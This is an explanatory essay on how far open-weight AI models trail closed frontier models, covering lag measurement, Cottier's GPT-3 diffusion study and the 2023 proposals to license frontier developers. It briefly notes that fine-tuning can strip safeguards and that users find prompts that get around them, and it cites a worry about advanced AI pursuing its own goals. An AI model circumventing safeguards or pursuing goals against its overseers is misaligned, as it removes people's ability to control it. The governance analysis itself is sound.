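# Open-weight AI models and the closed frontier: the lag that early governance proposals assumed, and what happened to it

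## What open weights are and how their lag is measured

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it. A closed model runs only on its developer's computers or those of a licensed host, and outsiders send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies, publish the weights of their main models.

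The difference matters to regulators because a company controls access to a closed model. Many proposals from 2022 and 2023 for governing advanced AI would have put duties on the handful of companies that could afford to train the strongest models, and some later laws tied duties to the amount of computation used in training. The longer open-weight models take to match closed ones, the more such rules can achieve before anyone can download an equivalent. Estimates of this lag depend a good deal on how it is measured.

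### Weights, and what it takes to run them

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Open-source software comes with its code and a license to change and redistribute it, and in science the term also covers data and methods. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025), so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. For governance, the missing parts matter less than the weights, which are enough to run the model and to fine-tune it (train it further on new data to change its behavior).

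Training is a large cost that a developer pays once per generation of models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes it as capital expenditure, requiring millions of hours of processor time over weeks or months, and describes running the model (inference) as an operating cost that recurs with every answer. A rough calculation shows the scale of the difference. Producing one token, a word or a piece of one, takes about two arithmetic operations for each weight in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), because it sends each token through only a few parts of the network. A million tokens therefore take about 2 × 10^17 operations (FLOP), not counting the extra work that long texts require. The research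 group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. That is about 28 million times as many operations as K3.1 Pro needs to produce a million tokens.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that one running copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen specialized chips. Serving a popular model to its users takes thousands. Anyone who downloads released weights gets the finished model without paying to develop it. Serving it to the public is still expensive, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that harmful use may not need that scale.

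The largest models are still expensive to run. Even at half a byte per weight, 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who have the hardware and expertise to serve and fine-tune them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if models come to rely on long computation at the time of use, each user will have to pay for it, making open weights both less useful and less dangerous. How far this applies to current open models is unclear. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), but a model that reasons at length can use many tokens on one task.

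### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, every request passes through those servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what this allows the developer to do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. A regulator can order the developer to take any of these steps. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, none of these steps affects that copy. Its holder can remove the safeguards, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware and share the result, all without the developer's knowledge.

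In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. That August, it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and report that gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could not have reversed the release. OpenAI and hosting sites could have made the model harder to get by no longer distributing it, but existing copies would have kept working.

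Safeguards released with the weights are weak too. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and a user who runs the model can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, but further training can change them back. Casper and colleagues hold that with enough data, further training can undo any safeguard, and that protective training can at most make that laborious. License terms bind only those who respect them or fear a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues argue that enforcement is limited, citing the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's license forbade military use.

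That leaves the measures a developer takes before release. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts thus removed about a sixth of the uncut version's gain over Kimi K3.

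Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro in two steps. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model was available first through the company's own apps and API, with the weights to follow by November 4. From October 23 until the weights came out, K3.1 Pro was in effect a closed model, and Moonshot could still have pulled it. The measured lag is up to twelve days longer if it is counted to the release of the weights instead of to October 23.

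### Lag and score gap

The lag of an open-weight model is a difference between two dates:

lag = D − T

Here D is the day an open-weight model reaches a given score, and T is the day a closed model first reached it. D is dated from the publication of the weights, so a model that its developer hosts without releasing the weights has no D yet.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, worked this out for the main open-weight releases since 2024. He took his scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. As Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains, the index is a single estimate of general capability across the company's tests. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, which makes it possible to compare models that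 sat different tests. K3.1 Pro scores 337. The first closed model at that level or above it was Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights, which puts T at September 1:

lag at release = November 4 − September 1 = 64 days

Counting from October 23, when people could use K3.1 Pro but not download it, would have given 52.

By December 3 the figure had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. The extra 29 days are the time since the weights came out. No open-weight model had scored higher in that time, so the best downloadable model was still at the level of September 1. Plotted over time, this running figure forms a sawtooth, rising by one day each day and dropping when a better open-weight model appears. People call both figures "the lag", but only the 64 days are D − T. The 93 days are the age, on a chosen date, of the closed level that open models have reached.

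The lag rises and falls as new models are released, so an average has to cover the whole period. Epoch AI calculated one for January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available, found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not clearly better than that model, and counted the days between the two dates. The lag averaged four months.

The score gap leaves time out. It is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. On December 3 the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points:

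score gap = 368 − 337 = 31 points

Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many tests into one score. It likens this gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The 8 and the 31 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

Points do not convert into days at a fixed rate either, because closed models improve in jumps and the lag in days depends on when those jumps happen. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in Raschka's table, scored 323 on December 3, 177 days after the closed frontier had reached that score. Ergo was 14 points below K3.1 Pro and 84 days further behind, while the 31 points between K3.1 Pro and the frontier corresponded to 93 days.

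The two measures also change in response to different events. When a closed developer releases a stronger model, the score gap widens immediately but the running lag doesn't change. If no developer then released a model for six months, the score gap would stay the same while the running lag grew by six months. A three-month lag can therefore accompany a large or small difference in ability.

Changing the index can also change T. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro first appeared with 55 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a separate score from the same company. That put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, so on this index the date used to calculate T comes from Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.1. The lowest estimate for 2026 is Raschka's two months. The highest is eight to ten months, which *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17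 benchmarks, gives for tests with unpublished questions.

### Looking backward and looking forward

All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have reached now. A regulator who has just learned of a dangerous ability in a closed model will instead want to know when an open-weight model will have it too.

*How far behind are open models?* explains why only the backward-looking question can be answered from the data. It sets a series of thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it counts the time from when a closed model first crosses it to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones on January 20, 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

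If the 130-day lag is recorded under January 2025, it measures how old the level was that R1 had just reached. It can also be recorded under September 2024 as the length of o1-preview's lead, though nobody could have known that length at the time.

The lag for today's best closed models can't be measured yet. No open-weight model had reached the 368 points of Claude Fable 5.2 by December 3, so we know only that the lag will be at least the time since that model came out. Leaving such unfinished cases out of an average biases it, a problem statisticians call censoring. Among the thresholds that closed models crossed in the last few months, only those that open models matched quickly have a measured lag. An average grouped by the closed model's date would therefore seem to shrink toward the present even if nothing had changed. Grouping lags by the open model's date avoids this problem but answers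 the less urgent question.

Estimating the forward-looking number requires extrapolation, and the result can vary widely with the choice of test. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and extended it. The line reached zero around December 3, 2026, about six months after he wrote. He then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks for which the same company had results, and the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. Dborin presented the two results as a warning about how hard model quality is to measure, and did not endorse the date. On December 3, Raschka's count on the Progress Index was 93 days.

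Another problem with T is that it records the day a closed model became available to the public, when the laboratory may have had the same ability for weeks or months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum, and systems that a company reserves for its own staff lie at the far end. Such systems rarely have public scores. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI likewise warns that its estimate may be too low, because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. One visible case in its data is Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, dated May 8, 2026, which is labeled "Unreleased" and has no ECI score.

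Suppose a developer finishes a model 60 days before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it 64 days after the release. The open model is then 64 days behind what the public could use and 124 days behind what the developer had. The 64-day lag is enough for a customer choosing between products, but a government that wants to know how long a capability existed before anyone could download it needs the 124-day lag, which can't be calculated from release dates alone.

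## GPT-3 and OPT-175B: the two-year lag of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in a paper at the end of May 2020. The company sold access through an API and never published the weights. Almost two years passed before researchers outside a handful of companies could download a comparable model. The most detailed account of that delay is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote during a fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and published in December 2022. It examines diffusion, the spread of a model, or of the knowledge needed to build it, from its first developer to others.

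Cottier's project took about 500 hours. He built a database of nine models, covering their training compute, cost, team size and release policy. He also consulted about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models and 13 on AI governance. Seven of the nine models were "GPT-3-like" by his definition, meaning they predict text one token at a time, use all their weights for every token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23. The other two, PanGu-alpha from Huawei and its partners and GPT-NeoX-20B from the volunteer collective EleutherAI, seemed to him to be unsuccessful attempts at such a model.

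### How long the lag was

Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in early May 2022. That was 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, the figure people usually take from the study. But DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, only 7 months after GPT-3's paper. DeepMind didn't publish the Gopher paper for another year and never released the weights.

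A government that wanted to know how soon a rival laboratory could build its own GPT-3 would have needed the 7-month figure, which no outsider could have calculated before December 2021. The 23-month figure measures how long it took before a wider group of researchers could run a copy themselves. Both figures count from the GPT-3 paper. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have had that paper ready four months earlier, which would make the lag to OPT-175B about 27 months.

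| Model | Date | Months after GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2020 | 7 | Better | DeepMind only |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | May 2022 | 23 | About 2% worse on shared tests | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | July 2022 | 25 | Probably worse by a similar amount | Anyone |
| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI) | August 2022 | 26 | Probably better | Applicants, on approval |

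OPT-175B only just met Cottier's standard for a replication of GPT-3. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average across the 14 benchmarks with results for both models, and 2% was the largest shortfall he would accept. He called this threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta's paper described the two models as comparable.

Readers soon objected that users found OPT much worse than GPT-3 in practice. One possible explanation was that users in 2022 were comparing OPT with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had improved since 2020. Cottier doubted that this explained much, since Meta seemed to have used the original GPT-3 scores where it could. But he accepted the objection, and wrote that if he were starting again he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. In January 2023 he added a note to the study saying that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely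 significantly less capable than GPT-3.

Access to OPT-175B was also limited, so it was not strictly an open-weight model. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied and had relevant publications, a group Cottier estimated at around 1,000 people, with a range of 200 to 3,000.

Anyone could download BLOOM, a 329-gigabyte model. More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, the collaboration that built it, and French research agencies contributed about €3 million of computing time. BLOOM's training data covered many more languages than GPT-3's, which probably made it more widely useful but no better in English.

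GLM-130B is a Chinese and English model. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by four and nine points on two other tests. Cottier suspected that they had picked favorable comparisons but still thought the model was probably better than GPT-3 overall. The announcement described the weights as publicly available, but in October 2022 Cottier found an application form much like Meta's.

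So none of the three models was clearly both free to download and as good as GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that as of November 15, 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. If OPT and BLOOM were as far behind GPT-3 as he later thought, the open-weight lag was probably longer than the study's well-known figure of 23 months.

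### Why copying took so long

The main obstacle was the price of computation. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 (with a range of $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including preliminary experiments and failed runs raises the estimated totals to about $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

Meta paid less largely because it started later. It trained on Nvidia's A100 chips, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for the V100 chips that OpenAI had used. By 2022 the two chips rented for similar prices. Meta's reported figures also imply that it got 47% of its chips' theoretical speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3, although Cottier cautioned that developers may measure this percentage differently. Together these differences make the computation about 5.6 times cheaper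 (312/125 × 47/21), which accounts for most of the sevenfold drop.

Experienced staff were the second obstacle. To show how skill and money substitute for each other, he used a simple model of the compute budget:

budget = K × Q × C × D / U

Q is the number of operations in the final training run, and C is the list price per operation on chips running at full speed. D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of full speed that the chips reach. K allows for tests and failures, so a K of 2 means the developer buys twice the compute of the final run.

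For GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q × C is about $0.8 million. A leading laboratory with its own chips might have D = 0.3, U = 0.5 and K = 2, and would spend about $1 million in all. A less practiced team renting its chips, with D = 0.63, U = 0.3 and K = 5, would spend about $8.6 million on the same model. Cottier concluded that only the top three to seven laboratories could replicate GPT-3 with $2 million, but that about four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them could do it with $10 million.

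EleutherAI had neither sum. It set out to replicate GPT-3 using computing time donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, a much weaker model with 20 billion weights. The model's main developer thought there was a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier considered this overconfident, but still gave the team a more than 20% chance of replicating GPT-3 in time if it had had enough compute.

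A lack of data or ideas held people back much less. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost about $660,000, by his estimate, and OpenAI's paper described the method in detail. Publishing the training settings alone saved imitators perhaps 8% of their compute costs.

Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips and the engineers. Cottier thought they had lacked the insight that simply making language models larger would be so useful and so predictable. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. Withholding the weights did not slow the spread of this insight, because the results in the paper were enough to convince a well-equipped rival.

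### The case for acting at the development stage

Cottier argued from these costs that anyone trying to limit diffusion should focus more on the development of models than on their deployment, meaning their use once trained. Running BLOOM on rented chips for a day cost about $240 and could produce 150 million English words. Producing text equal to 1% of Twitter's output for a year would cost about $160,000 in compute and $250,000 in wages. The largest deployment he thought anyone would find worthwhile would cost $2.6 million, about a fifth of the cost of developing such a model. Few organizations could train one, so there were fewer to influence at the development stage, and the developers were also best placed to deploy their models.

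Cottier retracted part of this in February 2023. Facebook had reported that running models took 70% of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure, compared with 20% for training and 10% for experiments, and Google had attributed about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy use to running models. He now believed that the most successful commercial models used far more compute in deployment than in development. He kept the recommendation because a developer has to pay for training up front but can start deployment small and expand. The correction changes little for small-scale misuse of a downloaded model, because a few hundred dollars a day is still enough.

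His recommendation also depended on the study's long-term concern, which was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He thought more of the danger came from such systems pursuing their own goals than from people misusing them, and restricting deployment would do less to prevent the first danger.

Of the inputs to AI development, he considered compute the best one to control. He left the design of such controls to others, and the proposals of 2023 to license frontier developers took up part of that work. His own suggestions concerned data and ideas:

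- Developers should stop publishing large new datasets, and could let outsiders train on a dataset without handing it over.
- Leading laboratories should discuss privately which algorithmic insights to withhold, and spend more on security.

He held these views tentatively, warning in Rethink Priorities' *Conclusion and Bibliography for “Understanding the diffusion of large language models”* that he was generalizing from a few cases in a narrow field. He added that many of his main conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

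### What would make diffusion harder to limit

According to Rethink Priorities, the very high cost of training and developers' decision to keep the weights private had together slowed the spread of GPT-3-like models. If training became cheap while the weights stayed private, secrecy about methods and better security would matter more, and their spread would be harder to limit overall.

Two comparisons support this. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, needed about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute, and OpenAI had released smaller versions of it. Cottier thought these differences explained why holding back GPT-3 had worked better than holding back GPT-2. In image generation, smaller developers had quickly produced rivals to OpenAI's DALL-E 2. One of them, Stable Diffusion, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and used chips about six times as efficient, so he estimated that it cost roughly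 1/36 as much to train as GPT-3.

The first condition was already weakening for language models. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They implied that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text used to train it. Training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, which for GPT-3 gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text equally well using about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third as much. He estimated that the final training run would cost about $0.3 million on a developer's own chips or $1 million on rented ones. Equal predicted accuracy at guessing the next token doesn't guarantee equal scores on particular tasks. Still, OPT-175B was an expensive way to match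 GPT-3 by the time Meta released it, and DeepSeek later achieved much larger savings of this kind.

### How his forecasts turned out

Cottier gave a 70% chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would match the best language models within a year and deliberately spread what it had built. He also expected a gap of more than two years between the leaders and some less well-funded groups, but he did not say who would be in each camp, and he never predicted that open-weight models would trail the frontier by two years.

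Cottier's 70% forecast has mostly held up so far. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from two to ten months, within his one-year limit. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was an exception, because open-weight models took more than a year to match it. Cottier named Meta as a possible generous follower, and it was one for a while, but the leading open-weight developers in 2026 are Chinese.

He also gave a 70% chance that the top three developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more secretive on average, and a 65% chance that Google would release fewer of its best language models. Both forecasts look right. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute in its report on the model, and Google has kept its main Gemini models closed. OpenAI did publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, but that was not its strongest model.

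He was only partly right to expect that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3. They do require more computation. Kimi K2.5 took about 18 times as many operations to train as GPT-3. But the higher cost did not keep the lag at two years, because well-funded followers could afford it and started sooner.

One still unresolved forecast is Cottier's view that deliberate open releases would more likely than not decline substantially after five years, from about the end of 2027. This would happen either because the leaders were too far ahead for anyone to copy or because the followers decided that publishing had become too dangerous. The first looks unlikely with a lag of a few months. On the second, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro but still published the weights.

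## The 2023 proposals to license a few frontier developers

A US Senate subcommittee discussed licensing AI developers in mid-2023, about half a year after Cottier published his study. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. At a hearing on July 25, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he saw the two parties converging on standards that included a licensing regime for high-risk AI development (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

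*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that same month, made the fullest argument for such a regime. It set out how a government could oversee the most capable models from training onward. Its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and research institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

This plan and others from 2023 draw on three premises:

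- Only a few organizations can pay to train a frontier model.
- Those few keep the weights closed, by choice or because the law makes them.
- Enough time passes before others copy a model for governments and defenders to act.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Meta was one of the few companies that could afford to train large models in 2023, but it released the weights. Only the last premise concerns the lag, for which the proposals include very few figures.

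### The case for checking models before release

Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any existing model was that dangerous, but considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might be.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance tends to rise smoothly with scale, but particular skills can improve suddenly. No developer can test for everything, and users also find new abilities after release. Telling a model to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks, and connecting it to outside tools can add further abilities.

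The "deployment safety problem" is that safeguards on a released model are unreliable, because users keep finding prompts that get around them. Developers also can't just remove every skill that someone might misuse, because the same skill may serve both an advertiser and a propagandist.

The "proliferation problem" is that a model can reach other people soon after it is developed, through open release, replication or theft. Many more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one.

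Together, these problems mean a developer may publish weights before anyone has discovered what the model can do, and can't take them back. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that checks have to happen before release. Some checks have to happen even earlier, because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

They proposed that developers, academics and civil society first write safety standards together. Developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, set the conditions of release according to the risk they found, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Regulators would also need information, which they could get through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections.

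The paper considered several enforcement tools. Voluntary certification would help but probably not be enough. A supervisory authority could fine developers or bar them from the market, but only after a violation. Developers could instead be required to get a license before wide deployment, much as a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine. A stricter version would also require a license for development, and could require security against theft and a risk assessment before training starts.

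*Frontier AI Regulation* opposed licensing the models of 2023, on the grounds that doing so could impose burdens out of proportion to the risk. Four researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, two of whom also worked on that paper, were still more tentative in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023). They told the White House that they were unsure whether even the next generation of models would warrant licenses. They recommended that developers report large training runs and that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power.

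To decide which models to cover, Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had yet used. They estimated the cost of such a training run at around $100 million or more. Models below the threshold could have a blanket exemption, at least initially, which would spare academics and small companies.

They called open release a potentially important public good, but compared dangerous models to security flaws, which researchers keep secret until the affected company can issue a patch. They wrote that it might be prudent to hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until developers could show that safe deployment was feasible. If a model had no known severe risk but a lot of uncertainty remained, its developer would restrict who could receive the weights and watch for problems for a period such as 12 months.

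That example suggests the plan would need roughly 12 months. At the lags estimated for 2026, an equivalent model would be available for download within that time, unless its developer was under the same restriction.

### One to two years, and a table of faster cases

The authors did not assume a long lag. They wrote that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, even when the original model was available only through an API. Elsewhere they used a looser phrase, "within several years". They gave five examples of how quickly AI capabilities had spread:

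| Original model | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN (Nvidia), which generates faces | Public use of the same model | Immediate | Nvidia published it |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind), which predicts protein structures | OpenFold | About 2 years | Researchers reproduced it and published the result |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | About 7 months | A rival laboratory trained a better model |
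| LLaMA (Meta) | Copies of the same model | About 1 week | Users posted the weights online without permission |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Alpaca (Stanford University) | About 3 months | Researchers trained LLaMA on an OpenAI model's outputs |

Anderljung and colleagues cautioned that these cases were not necessarily typical or the earliest of their kind. The times also measure different things: Gopher's 7 months is how long a rival laboratory needed, while LLaMA's week is how long it took to leak. Alpaca was an attempt to imitate ChatGPT cheaply, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the table that the method did not match the larger model.

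None of the five cases shows an open-weight language model matching a closed one. Cottier's figure of 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B would have been the obvious candidate, but he had already come to doubt that OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3.

The authors used these examples to argue for regulation. Because capabilities spread quickly, they thought it would be too late to begin checking models after release. But the same speed also weakens a license by shortening the time for which it can contain a capability. Suppose a regulator refuses to let one company release a model, and a second developer outside the regulator's reach can train an equally capable one a year later. The refusal then contains the capability for a year, or for three months if that is all the second developer needs.

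### Why the cost of training mattered

Anderljung and colleagues said they were uncertain whether highly capable models would continue to need large amounts of resources. Their plan relied partly on this need, which makes developers easier to regulate. They wrote that if "millions of actors rather than a handful" could build such models, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

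This comparison omits an intermediate case, in which a few dozen well-funded companies in several countries can train a near-frontier model. The companies would still be few enough to count, but no single government could license them all, and any one of them could make such a model widely available by publishing its weights.

The premise can also mean two things, because the cost of training the best model in the world was rising while the cost of matching any particular older model was falling. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from later in 2023 whose lead author was Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives figures for both. Computation for a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million and was forecast to cost $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by an estimate lower than Cottier's,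 but by September 2022 training an equally capable model would in theory have cost $450,000.

That is a tenfold fall in 27 months, or a halving about every eight months. If the same rate applied to a model that cost $100 million, matching it would cost about $10 million after 27 months and $1 million after four and a half years. Only a few companies could still be at the frontier throughout that time. But a model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears, so a regulator worried about a specific danger has to look at the falling cost of matching a model that poses it.

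Anderljung and colleagues recognized that the same number of operations would produce a more capable model each year, so a fixed threshold would let through increasingly dangerous models. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. They also noticed that someone could download a model just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed it. To address this, they suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold, which would mean from 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP upward.

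Kimi K2.5, a later model, was trained with about one seventeenth of the compute specified in the 2023 threshold, so the basic rule would have exempted it. The rule for open releases would have covered it only in the wider version, which starts at 10^24 operations.

### What other proposals said about open models

OpenAI's leaders had outlined their own plan in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published in May, six days after Altman's testimony. It dealt with systems far more capable than any that existed then, which the company thought might arrive within ten years. It proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, demand audits, and restrict deployment.

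Under the post's proposal, companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold" would need no licenses or audits. The post gives no lag, but Altman and his two coauthors did not expect high costs to keep others out for long. They wrote that the cost of building superintelligence "decreases each year" and that the number of organizations trying to build it was rising rapidly. They thought that stopping everybody would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make inspection feasible, but this would work only if dangerous projects were large enough to notice. The effect on open models also depends on where the threshold is set. OpenAI's later statement *AI progress and recommendations* said that open-source models at around the capability level of that time should face minimal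 additional regulation.

The head of Anthropic emphasized testing over licenses at the July hearing. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests during development and before release. He also wanted the United States to protect its AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers, and to fund research on how to test models. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially.

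His best-known figure is two to three years, the time within which he warned that AI systems might become able to fill in all the missing steps of a large-scale biological attack. Systems at the time could do this only partially and unreliably. He was forecasting when the danger would arise, not how long open models would take to catch up, which his written testimony does not estimate. The testimony mentions open models as one of three ways around a responsible company's safeguards. A malicious group could build its own system, steal one, or adapt an open model "if powerful enough open-source models become available".

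When senators questioned him, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said more bluntly that the scaling of open-source models was going down "a very dangerous path", because the developer no longer controls a model after an uncontrolled release, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*).

Other numbers in Amodei's testimony suggest that frontier models would quickly become cheaper to match. He said that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every year and that chip speed doubled every one to two years. If chip prices stay the same, reaching a given level of performance becomes eight to sixteen times cheaper after two years. A $100 million model would then cost $6 million to $13 million to match. Amodei used the figures to show how fast the frontier was moving and did not apply them to imitators.

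The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that started work in Washington in 2023, had the most restrictive plan for open models. It proposed strict liability for severe harm and a federal authority to monitor hardware and license frontier development. Under its draft definition, a model was frontier AI if it met any of several criteria, such as scoring 70% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The group had based its 70% threshold on the open models of the day. The best of them, Meta's Llama 2, scored 68.9%. The group saw no point in regulating anything weaker, since people could use Llama 2 instead. It promised to exempt open models that were already out but wanted to prevent the release of stronger ones, partly because developers might build on the strongest open model if governments ever tried to halt AI progress worldwide.

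In the comments on the group's launch announcement, one critic said that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70% and were not close to being dangerous. Others pointed out that a separate criterion, training on more than a trillion tokens, would cover most recent open models. Critics also thought it was misleading for the group to say its plan would not impede the vast majority of AI developers, given how many people worked with Llama 2. The group dropped the criterion on training data and reworded the claim. It also said it would offer a fast-track exemption for harmless models, and planned to add a lower tier in which developers would only have to report.

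The law was supposed to hold open models back, so the plan did not depend on their lagging by any particular time, but it did require Congress to act before better models came out. The Center for AI Policy expected newer open models to appear before Congress acted, and said it might then raise the threshold. If it kept doing that, the threshold would rise with the open models instead of stopping them. The critics' list of affected models also included Falcon and Qwen, whose developers were in Abu Dhabi and China, beyond the direct reach of a US licensing authority.

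Commenters also disagreed about what a threshold should track. One assumed that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous and that algorithmic efficiency would double every year. After a decade, efficiency would be about a thousand times higher, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would be just as dangerous. The commenter therefore suggested halving the threshold each year, and expected it to affect most people working with generative AI before long. Another wanted the threshold set as a percentage of the best current performance, so that it would rise with the frontier and spare everyone else. A rising threshold, however, would stop covering models that may still be dangerous.

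*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* is more cautious. It argues that some future models will probably be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but does not claim that any existing model was. Release might become safe later as society builds up defenses. Until then, developers could give selected researchers access or release a model in stages. The paper says they should test what someone could do by fine-tuning a model before they publish its weights. It lists licensing, liability and fines as ways for governments to enforce this, but does not recommend a particular mix.

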